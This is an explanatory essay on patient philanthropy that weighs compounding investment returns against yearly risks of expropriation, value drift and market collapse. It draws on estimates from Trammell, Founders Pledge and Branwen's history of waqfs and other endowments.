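# Expropriation, value drift and legal limits as risks to philanthropic funds that invest now and spend later

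## How investment returns and yearly risks of loss combine

Patient philanthropy means investing money meant for charity over a long period, possibly centuries, to give more later. Philip Trammell, an economist who studied the idea at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, explained the case for it in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020).

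His argument starts from the observation that most people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, and care less about their descendants than about themselves. Suppose a dollar of shares becomes $1.06 next year, while a given amount of wellbeing costs 4% more to buy because everyone is richer. People who are indifferent between the dollar now and the $1.06 next year must be discounting their own future wellbeing by about 2% a year. A donor without that preference can do about 2% more good with the same money by waiting a year, and the gain compounds with each further year. Land prices show how large the effect becomes. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as outright ownership, so someone who buys a plot and sells such a lease on it gets the land from year 100 onwards for about a tenth of its price.

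Trammell also expects later donors to know more. Nobody two centuries ago could have chosen to fund mosquito nets against malaria. Development economics is only a few decades old, and economists in the field have already changed their minds about methods several times.

These gains must be weighed against the risk that the money fails to reach its purpose. Expropriation is the taking of a fund's assets by a state or another power without fair payment. Value drift is a change in the aims of a donor or institution, so that the money goes to things the founder would not have approved. Markets can also collapse. The annual loss rate combines these risks into one number, the chance that the whole fund is lost to its purpose in a given year. Some writers call it a hazard rate or include it in a discount rate.

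### Expected wealth

Let S be the sum invested, r the yearly real return (growth after inflation), h the annual loss rate and t the number of years. A fund that survives holds S × (1 + r)^t. It survives with probability (1 − h)^t, and otherwise the founder's cause gets nothing. Expected wealth is the product of the two:

S × [(1 + r)(1 − h)]^t

Take $1 million at a real return of 5% for 100 years.

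| Annual loss rate | Chance of surviving 100 years | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | about $131 million |
| 0.5% | 61% | about $80 million |
| 2% | 13% | about $17 million |
| 4.5% | 1% | about $1.3 million |

The 0.5% row uses Trammell's tentative estimate of the yearly risk of loss, and the 4.5% row is derived from a critic's figure that 99% of organizations cease to exist within a century. Almost all of the dispute over patient philanthropy concerns risks between these two rates.

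These averages combine very unequal outcomes. At a loss rate of 2%, about 13 funds in 100 end with the full $131 million and the other 87 end with nothing. A donor who cares only about the average will accept that gamble, but one who wants some assurance of helping somebody may not.

### Two break-even tests

The fund's expected value grows as long as (1 + r)(1 − h) is greater than 1, which means h must be below r/(1 + r). At a 5% return, the limit is 4.8%. The yearly risk in the last row of the table is just below this limit, so waiting a century still yields a small expected gain.

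A dollar helps a rich recipient less than a poor one, so a fund can grow without doing more good if its recipients are also getting richer. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The benefit of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to what the person already consumes. If recipients' consumption grows at a yearly rate g, the expected good grows only when the fund's return r and yearly loss rate h satisfy (1 + r)(1 − h) > 1 + g, which means h must be below (r − g)/(1 + r). With a 5% return and 2% growth, the limit is about 2.9%. At a loss rate of 3.5%, the fund's expected value would still grow, but the expected good it could do would shrink.

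The online essay *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* applies a version of this test without any risk of loss. It compares a 5.2% real return on world shares with 2.62% yearly growth in the income cutoff for the poorest tenth of humanity, and concludes that waiting is better. One commenter proposed accounting for value drift and loss of control by subtracting their yearly risk from the return, so that a 1% risk reduces 5.2% to 4.2%. This subtraction is close to the exact formula. On the essay's figures, waiting stops being better when the yearly risk of loss reaches about 2.5%.

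The result also depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful as people get richer. A second commenter doubted the logarithmic curve, arguing that going from £1,000 a year to £2,000 surely matters far more than going from £20,000 to £40,000. The essay's author replied that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, sometimes uses a steeper curve, on which the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to consumption raised to the power 1.59. With that exponent, the highest tolerable loss rate falls from 2.9% to 1.7% in the example above, and from 2.5% to about 1% on the essay's own figures.

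Trammell put the second test another way when he told Wiblin and colleagues that "the drift rate acts like an effective impatience rate for yourself". Under logarithmic utility, the gap between r and g equals the investing public's rate of impatience, and a patient donor gains by not sharing that impatience. If the fund's loss rate equals that gap, the donor loses this advantage and should be indifferent between giving now and later.

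One of his examples shows how quickly annual losses erode the advantage of waiting. He calculated that after about 279 years at a 4.4% return, money given to ordinary investors in rich countries would create more welfare than the same sum given to the world's poorest today. Those investors would by then be some 250 times richer than now, but the fund would have grown 165,000-fold. He does not recommend such a gift, but uses it to set a lower bound on the value of waiting. The calculation leaves out losses. With logarithmic utility, an annual loss rate of 0.5% raises the break-even time from 279 years to about 356, and a rate of 2% raises it to more than 2,100 years. Above 2.3%, the fund never breaks even.

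### How fast to spend

A fund can give a little each year instead of saving everything for one distant gift, and the yearly risk of loss then helps determine how fast it should spend. The standard tool for this is a model of saving that Frank Ramsey published in 1928. Applied to philanthropy, it describes a fund that earns a return r on the money it keeps and produces utility with the money it spends, with later utility discounted at a rate δ. Ramsey thought it indefensible to discount wellbeing merely because it comes later, but a philanthropist who agrees with him still has reason to discount for the chance that the money will never be used as intended, because someone has seized the fund, its trustees' values have drifted, or humanity has died out.

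Where η measures how steeply the value of extra spending falls, the best share of the fund to spend each year is

[δ + (η − 1) × r] / η

With logarithmic utility (η = 1), the share to spend each year equals δ, whatever the return. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also lets the fund afford to give more now, and the two effects cancel. If the loss rate is the only reason to discount, the fund should spend a share equal to that rate each year. A fund starting with $1 million would then spend $5,000 in its first year at a loss rate of 0.5%, or $20,000 at 2%. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year, which under this rule suits only a donor with a 5% discount rate.

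This simple result holds only for logarithmic utility. With η at 1.59, a 5% return and a 0.5% loss rate, the best share to spend each year is about 2.2%, more than four times the share under logarithmic utility. The model also assumes that the fund is the only donor to its cause and that δ is constant. If the risk of loss is high now and will fall later, the fund should spend faster at the start.

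### What shareholders have earned

The 5% return used so far has been an assumption. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, estimate that US shares returned 6.6% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2025, enough to turn $1 into $3,296 in real terms. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* uses a worldwide figure of 5.2%, which comes from the previous year's edition and covers 125 years. Edward McQuarrie, who has studied US stock and bond records back to 1792, cites an estimate by the same team of about 4.3% for the world outside the United States, which left an investor there with less than a tenth of an American investor's final wealth.

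Nobody in 1900 could be sure which country's shares would do best. Quoting the US figure as the return on shares is therefore survivorship bias, the error of judging from the markets or institutions that lasted and ignoring those that did not. The trade publication Investment Officer, reporting on the launch of the 2026 *Yearbook*, lists total losses for shareholders in Russia in 1917 and 2022 and in China in 1949.

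The bias does not seem large enough to bring the twentieth-century return on a portfolio spread over the world down to about 2%. One critic of long-lived funds has suggested that figure for a count that includes tsarist Russia, Germany, imperial Japan and the communist states. But the data behind the *Yearbook* include the Russian and Chinese wipeouts. According to *Global Investment Returns*, the project's page at Cambridge Judge Business School, they also cover more than 98% of the stock market value that existed in 1900, so few failed markets of any size can be missing.

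A figure of 2% is plausible for a fund confined to one country. In *Stocks for the Long Run?*, Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021) gathered about 2,700 years of returns from 39 developed countries. They included the wars, hyperinflations and exchange closures that earlier researchers had often left out, and counted a country as developed only on evidence available to investors at the time. They then sampled this record repeatedly to simulate many 30-year investments. The investor lost money after inflation in 12.1% of cases, compared with 1.2% when the same method used only US data. One dollar became 47 cents or less in the worst 5% of cases and $23.30 or more in the best 5%. Japan had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989, and its shareholders lost 21% after inflation over the next 30 years.

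Even after excluding every period in which a country suffered invasion, defeat or civil war, McQuarrie found that 13 of 19 markets outside the United States had a losing stretch of 20 years, and seven had one of 30 years. Only Italy's investors lost money over 50 years. *The Long-Horizon Returns of Stocks, Bonds, and Bills* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2021) estimates that the chance of a real loss over 30 years is higher for bonds (27%) and short-term government bills (37%) than for domestic shares (13%).

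These results are all for single countries, and a fund that invested worldwide would have escaped the worst of them. Its likely return is still below the historical average. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that world shares returned 3.5% a year over the past 25 years, and Investment Officer reports that the *Yearbook* projects 4.2% a year for the coming generation. The table shows what each figure implies if recipients' income grows at 2% a year and utility is logarithmic.

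| Real return | Basis | $1 million after 100 years, if nothing goes wrong | Money grows if h is below | Good done grows if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | US shares since 1900 (Dimson and colleagues) | $597 million | 6.2% | 4.3% |
| 5.2% | World shares over 125 years (*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*) | $159 million | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| 4.2% | Projection for world shares (Investment Officer) | $61 million | 4.0% | 2.1% |
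| 3.5% | World shares over the past 25 years (Cambridge Judge Business School) | $31 million | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| 2.0% | Critic's suggestion | $7 million | 2.0% | 0% |

At a 2% return, waiting achieves nothing even in a fund with no risk of loss. The last column somewhat understates the value of waiting in the lower rows, because only the gap between returns and growth matters, and low returns often coincide with slow growth.

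Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that he also avoids relying on the familiar 7% figure from the US record, partly because of survivorship bias, but he thinks a patient investor might beat the market by riding out its swings, including with borrowed money. But borrowing to invest raises h as well as r. Dimson and colleagues note that shares have several times lost more than 70% of their real value, and a fund that had borrowed enough to hold twice its own capital in shares would be bankrupt after a 50% fall.

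### Partial and total losses

The usual convention counts partial losses, such as a crash that halves a fund, in the return r, and counts only total losses, such as a revolution that takes the whole fund, in the yearly risk of loss h. Market returns already include the bad years, so including crashes in h would count them twice. A fund can also recover from a partial loss if later returns are good enough, but no return can rebuild a fund from zero. The standard models use logarithmic utility, which treats having nothing left as infinitely bad.

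A commenter on this convention objected that two chances of losing half one's assets seem about as bad as one chance of losing them all. That is exactly right for expected wealth, since a 2% yearly chance of losing half and a 1% yearly chance of losing everything both multiply it by 0.99 each year. The reply that diminishing returns make the total loss worse is strong for a fund that is its cause's only funder. It is much weaker for one donor among many, because the cause would keep most of its money if that donor lost everything.

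The objection matters most for losses that do not appear in a market index. When the US government made its citizens sell their gold at below-market prices, share returns did not reflect the owners' losses, nor would they reflect the losses from a special tax on large charitable endowments. Such losses are too small to count in h as the convention defines it and too selective to show up in r, so the conventional calculation omits them. Adding them to h in proportion to their size corrects this, so a 1% yearly chance of losing a fifth of the fund counts as 0.2%.

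## The view that the risks are small enough to justify waiting

### Trammell's estimate

Trammell's figure of 0.5% a year covers value drift and expropriation together. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had taken "a cursory look" at foundations and other institutions of the past thousand years, most of them from the last few hundred. Those that were meant to last and had fairly well-defined values typically went about 200 years before drifting, which works out to 0.5% a year. He had not written up the exercise and did not list the institutions.

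He left out family trusts, which he said had done quite badly, because the kind of fund he had in mind would not resemble one. That is a fair reason, but leaving them out lowers the estimate, and the lower estimate applies only to a fund that avoids the weaknesses of family trusts.

It is also hard to tell when drift began. ScotsCare, a London charity some 400 years old, still helps poor Scots in the city. If its founder cared about the poor in general and chose Scots only because they were especially needy at the time, the charity may have drifted from his purpose by following his instructions. Medieval religious orders are a clearer case of drift. Several began with strict vows of poverty and had palaces two centuries later. Reformers then revived the early ideals in new branches, but the money stayed with the original orders.

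At a constant annual risk of 0.5%, funds would last 200 years on average, and half would fail within 138 years. The religious orders seem to follow a different pattern, with little risk in the first generations and more later. If that pattern is typical, 0.5% overstates the annual risk of waiting a few decades and understates that of waiting several centuries.

### Separate estimates for seizure and drift

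An independent researcher attempted a fuller breakdown in 2020, starting with expropriation. Two of the 23 countries in Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's stock market data, Russia and China, seized private assets nationwide between 1900 and 2018. That is a rate of about 0.05% a year if countries are weighted by market size, and 0.07% if they are weighted equally. The researcher doubled the 0.05% to 0.1% to allow for governments that take property only from particular people or groups, but suspected that 0.1% was too high.

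Two seizures in some 2,700 country-years are too few to estimate the rate precisely; it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3% a year. Even 0.3% is far below the 2.9% limit for a fund that earns 5% while its recipients' income grows at 2%.

The researcher took the 0.5% figure for drift in institutions from Trammell, so the agreement between the two writers doesn't independently confirm it. The researcher also noted that an estimate of how often nations cease to exist came to the same figure. After adding the chances that human extinction or advanced AI would make the money useless, the researcher put the total for an institution at between 0.5% and 2.3% a year. The top of this range is too low on the researcher's own numbers, since the highest values for the separate risks add up to about 3.75%, including 3% for AI. The total is 2.3% only with a lower AI figure of 1.8%, which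 already includes extinction.

The total also leaves out changes in giving opportunities. The researcher thought these could plausibly add or subtract 10 percentage points a year, which is more than all the other risks combined.

Individual donors drift much faster than institutions. The evidence comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Its surveys suggest that about 60% of members are still involved after four or five years. In a poll of one member's contacts, 45% were still involved after five years. About 40% of people who signed a pledge to donate part of their income did not report keeping it, though some may have given without reporting it.

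The first two figures imply that between 10% and 15% of members leave each year, and the researcher settled on about 10%. At that rate, a donor who plans to save privately and give in ten years has a 35% chance of still wanting to. No return considered so far would make up for that risk. Some people who leave a movement presumably keep giving, so 10% may overstate the loss, but the risk is still a strong reason for a patient donor to commit the money to an institution early.

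A researcher at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, looked instead for upper and lower bounds on the annual loss of assets. The lower bound was 0.1%. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, or about 0.2% a year, and the researcher reduced this figure because Ord seems to expect most of the danger later. The upper bound was 4%, the share of US nonprofits that close each year. Many nonprofits have to raise money constantly to stay open, unlike a fund with its own capital.

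One reader objected that closures of single charities are a poor guide to wars, depressions and hyperinflation, which would hit many funds at once. The reader thought 1% was a realistic guess. The researcher largely agreed and revised the model. For value drift, the researcher guessed 2% a year for a strongly committed donor who appoints several trustees and uses a suitable legal vehicle, such as a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants).

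A 1% risk of loss and a 2% risk of drift add up to about 3% a year, slightly above the 2.9% limit. The researcher still favoured waiting, partly because later donors should know more about where to give.

| Risk | Yearly rate | Source of the estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift and expropriation of long-lived institutions | 0.5% | Trammell | Judgment, from an informal look at history |
| Nationwide expropriation | 0.05% | Independent researcher | Data: two cases in 23 countries |
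| All expropriation | 0.1% | Independent researcher | Judgment: the previous figure doubled |
| Drift of institutions | 0.5% | Independent researcher | Mostly borrowed from Trammell |
| Drift of individuals | 10% | Independent researcher | Data: surveys of one young movement |
| All risks to an institution, including extinction and AI | 0.5–2.3% | Independent researcher | Mostly judgment |
| Loss of assets, lower bound | 0.1% | Founders Pledge researcher | Judgment, from Ord's estimate |
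| Loss of assets, upper bound | 4% | Founders Pledge researcher | Data: closures of US nonprofits |
| Drift with a committed donor and a legal vehicle | 2% | Founders Pledge researcher | Judgment |

Only three of these rates are based on counts of actual cases, and none of the three measures what happens to charitable funds designed to last for centuries.

### Why the risks matter little over ten years

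Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) compares giving away $1 million now with investing it for ten years and then giving. Its model multiplies three factors: the financial return, the "persistence" of the money and its purpose, and the change in how much good a dollar can do. In the model, waiting did nine times as much good as giving now on average, and had a 70% chance of doing more good. The likely results ranged from a tenth as much good to almost 40 times as much. Persistence had the least influence of the three factors.

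The finding is unsurprising over ten years. At a yearly loss rate of 0.5%, a fund has a 95% chance of surviving a decade and a 61% chance of surviving a century. Those chances fall to 79% and 10% at a rate of 2.3%, and to 66% and 2% at 4%. The finding therefore supports short waits much better than long ones.

Most of the ninefold gain comes from what donors might learn. At a 5% return and a 0.5% loss rate, the expected value of the money grows by only about 55% in ten years. The rest depends largely on a survey of experts, many of whom saw a meaningful chance that research would make giving more than ten times as effective. Their answers concerned gifts meant to benefit the long-term future, which is a young field of study. Researchers have had longer to compare charities that help people alive today, and for gifts to those people Founders Pledge estimated an average gain of 2.1 times and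 found waiting better in only half of cases. The risk of loss matters more for a donor who expects to learn less than the experts predicted.

### The argument from uncertainty

Howie Lempel, one of the podcast's interviewers, asked Trammell how much the loss rate mattered. Trammell said it could matter a lot, but that nobody knows the rate, and that this uncertainty favours investing because the rate might be quite low.

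Suppose a fund's yearly loss rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. Its chance of surviving 100 years is 90% at the lower rate and 0.6% at the higher one, so its overall chance is the average of the two, 46%. A constant rate of about 0.8% would give the same chance. At a constant 2.55%, the average of the two rates, the chance would be 8%.

The effect grows with time because funds facing high rates tend to be eliminated early, so almost all the later survivors faced the low rate. In this example, the equivalent constant rate is 2.3% over ten years, 0.8% over 100 and 0.24% over 500. The economists Christian Gollier and Martin Weitzman argued similarly in 2010 that when discount rates are uncertain, the rate for the distant future should fall towards the lowest possible value.

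The argument assumes that the true rate stays much the same from year to year and that a very low rate is reasonably likely. If the rate were instead drawn afresh each year between 0.1% and 5%, good and bad years would average out, and the fund's chance of lasting a century would return to 8%. If the rate is fixed but has only a 10% chance of being 0.1%, the chance of lasting a century falls to just under 10%. And if the possible rates are 2% and 5%, the equivalent rate over a century is 2.6%, so uncertainty helps a fund little when even the lower possible rate is substantial.

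Uncertainty about investment returns has a similar effect, and the Founders Pledge researcher's model included it. The model gave a gain of about 1% from waiting one year but more than tenfold from waiting ten. The ten-year figure was unstable, ranging from 13 to 13,000 across repeated simulations.

Carl Shulman, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that cases of explosive growth dominate such results. The model sampled investment growth and the value of extra spending independently, so some simulated donors became very rich while each further dollar did as much good as the first. That is implausible in a small field. If all the money devoted to a neglected cause earns 20% a year, it grows sixfold in ten years, and donors will have used up many of the best opportunities. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar would then do a sixth as much good. Constant returns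 are more realistic in global health, where even large donations are a small part of total spending.

The objection is weaker against the survival calculation, since no fund's chance of surviving can exceed 100%. But it does apply to estimates of what the surviving funds could achieve. If one patient fund lasts for centuries, others probably will too, and they would compete for the same investments and giving opportunities. Trammell himself told Wiblin and colleagues that interest rates in the ancient world were high because owners so often lost their property to pillage, and that returns would fall if patient investors came to own most of the world's wealth. Low risk and high returns are therefore less likely to occur together than a model that draws them independently implies.

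### Proposed safeguards

Supporters of waiting also argue that a fund can lower its own risk, most simply by holding assets in several countries. If two donors with the same aims keep equal sums in France and Australia, a revolution in France costs their cause only half its money. Foreign land and buildings are probably the hardest assets for a donor's own government to seize. The financial writer William Bernstein concluded that, for private investors, guarding against expropriation probably costs more than it is worth.

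Trammell went further and proposed that many donors run their own funds while agreeing on a common rate of spending. A donor who disagreed with the rate could save everything if it seemed too fast, or spend everything if it seemed too slow. He thought this arrangement was more likely to last than one giant fund under a rich person's name.

Splitting money among several funds makes it more likely that some of it survives. If ten equal funds each face an independent 2% yearly risk of being wiped out, the chance that at least one survives a century is 76%, compared with 13% for a single fund. The expected share of the money that survives is 13% either way. Splitting still helps if the first dollars a cause receives do the most good, because ten small funds are much less likely to leave it with nothing. It helps less against a world war or a financial collapse, which could destroy all ten together.

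Trammell suggested guarding against value drift with a charter that states the fund's purpose and makes it easy for outsiders to sue if trustees depart from it. This suits a founder who is certain of a simple moral theory. Other founders face a trade-off, because a strict charter also preserves their mistakes, such as the Rhodes Scholarships' original exclusion of women. But if the charter only tells trustees to do whatever seems best, a court will struggle to decide whether they have broken it.

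One compromise, which Trammell had heard from the philosopher William MacAskill, is a committee that replaces one member at a time. Most members would always have served with their predecessors, and no single successor could redirect the fund. If new members come from a community of people who share the founder's outlook, the fund's aims can change as that community learns, but the community's own values may also drift.

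None of the estimates measures how much these safeguards reduce the yearly risk. The Founders Pledge researcher guesses that together they reduce drift from 10% for individuals to 2% for a donor with a good legal vehicle.

### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

In November 2021, Founders Pledge launched a fund with about $1 million to put the idea into practice. The fund's current page, *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, lists its size as $3,249,320. Until an exceptional opportunity or emergency arises, the fund may give away less than 1% of its assets a year, mainly to keep its grantmakers in practice.

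According to Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024), the fund's money is in a low-cost global stock index fund. By November 2024, the £1.52 million that donors had put in had grown by about 30%. The fund gave $2,000 in 2022 for research on nuclear security funding, $2,000 in 2023 to a fund for reducing catastrophic risks and $2,600 in 2024 to a British policy institute. Its largest grant so far, $5,393, went in September 2025 to METR, which measures how fast AI systems are gaining abilities.

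The 2025 grant was about 0.17% of the fund's present size. If the fund matched its spending to Trammell's 0.5% risk of loss, it would give about $16,000 a year. But that rule applies to a cause's only donor, and a fund that thinks other donors already spend too quickly has reason to spend less.

The fund has adopted some of the safeguards. It is a special trust under British law, and a committee of five, including Trammell, decides on grants. Its shares are spread across the world, which protects it if one market collapses, but it is a single fund in one country, so a hostile British law could affect all of it. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* describes the trust as part of Founders Pledge's UK company, so for now the fund also depends on the organization that created it.

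Founders Pledge plans to make the fund an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it then holds at least $10 million. In 2024, Founders Pledge hoped the fund would reach $10 million within a couple of years. With a 5% return and no further gifts, the fund would have only about $4 million by late 2031, so its independence depends on new donors.

### Artificial intelligence

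In 2020, Trammell thought advanced AI could make a waiting fund's money useless, either by destroying humanity or by making everyone so rich that nobody needed philanthropy. It could also raise investment returns or give donors better ways to use their money. And it might reduce the yearly risk of loss by helping institutions stay faithful to their founders' values and making property more secure. He called all this speculative, but agreed that a donor who expected such AI within about a decade should not pass up the chance to spend now.

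The independent researcher's 3% figure for AI came from a forecast, also made in 2020, of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2043. The 3% is an upper bound because it is based on the assumption that human-level AI would always make money worthless. The forecast is now out of date. Founders Pledge reported in 2024 that experts had come to expect advanced AI sooner.

If AI could make money worthless sooner, the yearly risk is higher but applies for fewer years. Suppose there is an even chance of this happening within ten years, and no such risk afterwards. The risk is then 6.7% a year for a decade, and a fund earning 5% a year would lose about a fifth of its expected value over that time. Over a century, the fund's expected value would still grow about 66-fold, because 5% growth multiplies it by 131 and the risk halves it only once.

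A better reason to give now is that the money might change how AI turns out. Trammell and Robert Wiblin, the podcast's host, compared this with rays from space that had a 1% chance each year of wiping out humanity. If nobody could build a defence, the rays would only add one percentage point to the yearly risk. But if money could prevent the disaster, spending it early might be worth far more than any investment return.

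Founders Pledge acknowledged in 2024 that news about AI had led some donors to reconsider patient philanthropy. It advised those who saw AI as the more urgent need to split their giving between the Patient Philanthropy Fund and causes that need money now, such as its own Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. The patient fund did not treat AI's progress as the emergency it was saving for. In 2025, it again made a single small grant, and Founders Pledge described the quiet year as exactly what protecting the long-term future looks like.

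## The view that long-lived funds fail too often

The economist Robin Hanson argued that people in the very distant future are extremely cheap to help. At a 2% return, money grows about 10^103-fold in 12,000 years. Even with only a one-in-a-thousand chance that anyone receives it, the expected gain is a googol (10^100) to one. The online post *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* took up this argument and found no objection strong enough to outweigh a gain that large.

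Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, replied in the comments that one is easy to find in the history of institutions. He cited an estimate that 99% of organizations die within a century. At that rate, the chance of surviving 120 centuries is 1 in 10^240, which is small enough to outweigh Hanson's googol. Branwen concluded that the case for perpetuities (funds intended to last forever) was "completely non-existent".

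Losing 99% of organizations in a century equals the 4.5% annual loss rate considered earlier. At that rate, a fund earning 5% a year barely grows in expected value. At the 2% return that Branwen thinks more realistic, $1 million would have an expected value of only about $72,000 after a century.

Over 12,000 years, neither calculation is reliable. Hanson's one chance in a thousand implies a loss rate of about 0.06% a year, below even the Founders Pledge researcher's lower bound. Branwen's figure holds only if the 4.5% is certain. Someone who saw a 1% chance that the true rate was 0.01% a year would put the fund's chance of survival at 0.3%, three times Hanson's figure. When a reader raised this kind of uncertainty, Branwen answered that it was pure theory and didn't affect his evidence. Hanson's argument has a worse problem with its growth figure, a googol, which exceeds the number of atoms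 in the observable universe. For a fund that waits a century or two, the dispute is about whether 4.5% is roughly right.

### Where the 99% comes from

The figure probably comes from an article by Mike Darwin, a copy of which is on Branwen's website. Darwin wanted to know how long a cryonics organization, which stores bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, might last. In 2009, a Japanese research firm checked the founding dates of 1,975,620 businesses and found that 21,666, or 1.1%, were over 100 years old. Darwin took that percentage to be a business's chance of surviving a century.

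But 1.1% is the share of existing firms that are century-old. It equals the chance of lasting a century only if the same number of firms start every year and firms of all ages face the same risk. If the number of new firms had grown by 2% a year, the same data would imply that 8% of firms last a century, an annual loss rate of 2.5%. Heavy losses among young firms bias the figure in the other direction. Darwin also found that many of the century-old firms had gone through takeovers or changed their business entirely, so a founder who cared about the original purpose would consider some of the survivors failures.

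Businesses are a poor guide to how long endowed charities last, and Darwin's figure leaves out religious and academic institutions, which include many of the oldest endowments. He reports that about 95% of US nonprofits fail within 30 years, but many of those depend on continual fundraising.

Branwen's own essay *The Narrowing Circle* contains a better comparison. It quotes a 2001 article by the economist Timur Kuran on the waqf, a charitable endowment under Islamic law that is in principle permanent. Most waqfs held land or buildings, but a "cash waqf" held money and lent it at interest. Kuran cites a finding that only a fifth of cash waqfs survived beyond a century. That is an annual loss rate of 1.6%, about a third of Branwen's figure and three times Trammell's. At that loss rate, a fund would still gain from waiting if it earned a 5% return, but not if it earned 2%.

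### What happened to the endowments of the past

Besides the 99% figure, Branwen cites historical examples. The Greek and Roman world had countless endowed temples and hospitals, and he knows of none that still exists. India's Buddhist monasteries succumbed to a resurgent Hinduism and to Muslim expansion. Some of Japan's became military powers, until rivals such as the warlord Oda Nobunaga crushed them. In England, where property was otherwise remarkably secure, the Catholic Church owned about a quarter of the land, by Branwen's estimate, before Henry VIII took the monasteries' share between 1536 and 1540. Bishops, cathedrals and parishes kept much of their land under the new Church of England.

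Waqfs provide the most detailed evidence, and by Kuran's figures they were enormous. They owned three-quarters of Turkey's arable land in 1923, and around the same time an eighth of Egypt's cultivated land and a seventh of Iran's. They held half of Algeria's agricultural land in the mid-nineteenth century. At the end of the eighteenth century, about 20,000 Ottoman waqfs had a combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue.

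Rulers did seize waqfs, especially after a conquest or a change of dynasty. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took scores of waqfs, including hundreds of villages they held, to pay for his army and public works. Soon after breaking away from the empire, Greece seized waqf land covering about a third of its territory. Officials usually claimed that the property had belonged to the state all along or that the founder had never really owned it.

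But many seizures failed. At least six Mameluke rulers of Egypt tried to confiscate major waqfs in the two and a half centuries before 1517, and judges largely stopped them. Mehmed's son gave back the land his father had taken. Kuran concludes that waqf property was relatively secure by the standards of its time and place.

That security explains much of the waqf's popularity. Adıgüzel and Kuran (2024) studied Istanbul waqf deeds from 1453 to 1923 and found that ordinary waqfs, those founded by people outside the sultan's circle, served mainly to shelter wealth. A founder could appoint himself manager and draw a large salary. Many waqfs were therefore only partly charities, and they flourished where rulers might seize private property. They faced harsher conditions than a fund would under a more dependable legal system.

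Insiders may have done as much damage as rulers. In fourteenth-century Shiraz, Iran, corrupt managers gained control of practically all the assets of 500 waqfs. In 1552, the wife of Sultan Suleyman endowed a huge soup kitchen in Jerusalem for the poor and the devout. Within a few generations, some of the region's richest families were drawing income from the endowment, and an Ottoman governor had got himself onto the payroll. The government in Istanbul repeatedly cut the list of beneficiaries, but the managers kept adding the upper classes back. Even so, the kitchen operated for centuries.

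### Trammell's replies

Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, responded to Branwen's comment, and Branwen later answered him in the same online thread.

Trammell suggested that many of the failed philanthropies were perhaps never meant to be permanent. Branwen is much more convincing on this point. Donors paid priests to say masses for their souls until the Second Coming, and Islamic law did not allow a temporary waqf. Most of these institutions also closed for reasons other than reaching a planned end date.

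They were not designed to accumulate money, though. A patient fund should withstand losses better than a charity that spends its income every year, because it has a growing reserve to absorb them. But it also has fewer people to defend it. Kuran notes that judges could override a waqf's founding deed if they had popular support and the opponents of change were poorly organized, and a fund saving for people who are not yet born has no beneficiaries who could organize.

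Trammell also argued that the number of failed waqfs is misleading, because one conquest can destroy thousands of them at once. If such a wave of seizures has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, a waqf has a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Splitting a billion-dollar waqf into a billion one-dollar waqfs would not change that chance, but somebody who saw all of them disappear might conclude that the odds of survival were below one in a billion. Branwen did not see the relevance, because real waqfs had separate managers and endowments. He added that "the percentage is what it is" and that correlation affects only how confident one can be in the failure rate.

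Trammell is right that what matters statistically is the number of independent disasters in the record, which is small. Suppose Branwen's examples amount to five independent regions, each of which lost all its endowments within 1,000 years. That outcome has a 10% chance if each region's yearly risk is 0.1%, a 97% chance if it is 0.5%, and is almost certain at 2% or 4.5%. The history is therefore evidence against very low rates, but it is little help in choosing between Trammell's estimate and Branwen's.

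However, this does not support the 0.5% figure. Waqfs also failed for local reasons unrelated to conquest, such as theft by their managers.

### Whether risk grows with size

Branwen believes that large fortunes attract attempts to seize them and that a fund as rich as a country will face the dangers a country faces. Trammell replied that nobody had shown that risk rises with size. He countered the example of seized Church land with pogroms, in which mobs attack people who may own little. Branwen found the comparison weak because the poor have almost nothing to take. He added that his argument holds even if size doesn't matter, and he is clearly right about that, since a 4.5% risk would be ruinous for a fund of any size.

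Neither has good data on whether size matters. Famous seizures cannot settle the question, because small endowments that vanished left fewer traces. The Mameluke rulers went after major waqfs, which supports Branwen's view that wealth invites attack, but those waqfs mostly survived, which suggests that wealth also helps with defence. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that a large fund can afford better legal protection, and that the upheavals that ended the waqfs also destroyed many small fortunes. Lempel worried that past cases might be no guide, because patient funds that came to own a sizeable part of the economy would provoke an unprecedented reaction.

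Carl Shulman, who had criticized the Founders Pledge researcher's model, accepts that the risk rises once a fund is large compared with other foundations. But he argues that a fund can reassess its position every year and spend faster as the threat grows. It can also grow many times over before it is as large as the Gates Foundation.

As an invented example, suppose the yearly risk is 0.5% for a fund of up to $1 billion and rises by one percentage point with each tenfold increase in size. With a 5% return and 2% growth in recipients' income, the fund should keep growing until it reaches about $230 billion, which would take about 250 years starting from $1 million. Rising risk limits how large a fund should grow, but it is not a reason to avoid starting one.

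Shulman's reply depends on trustees seeing the threat in time. They can respond to a decade of hostile debate about the fund's wealth, but they could do little about a ruler like Mehmed II, who wanted money for his army. A government planning a seizure might also begin by freezing the fund's accounts.

### Institutions that outlive their purpose

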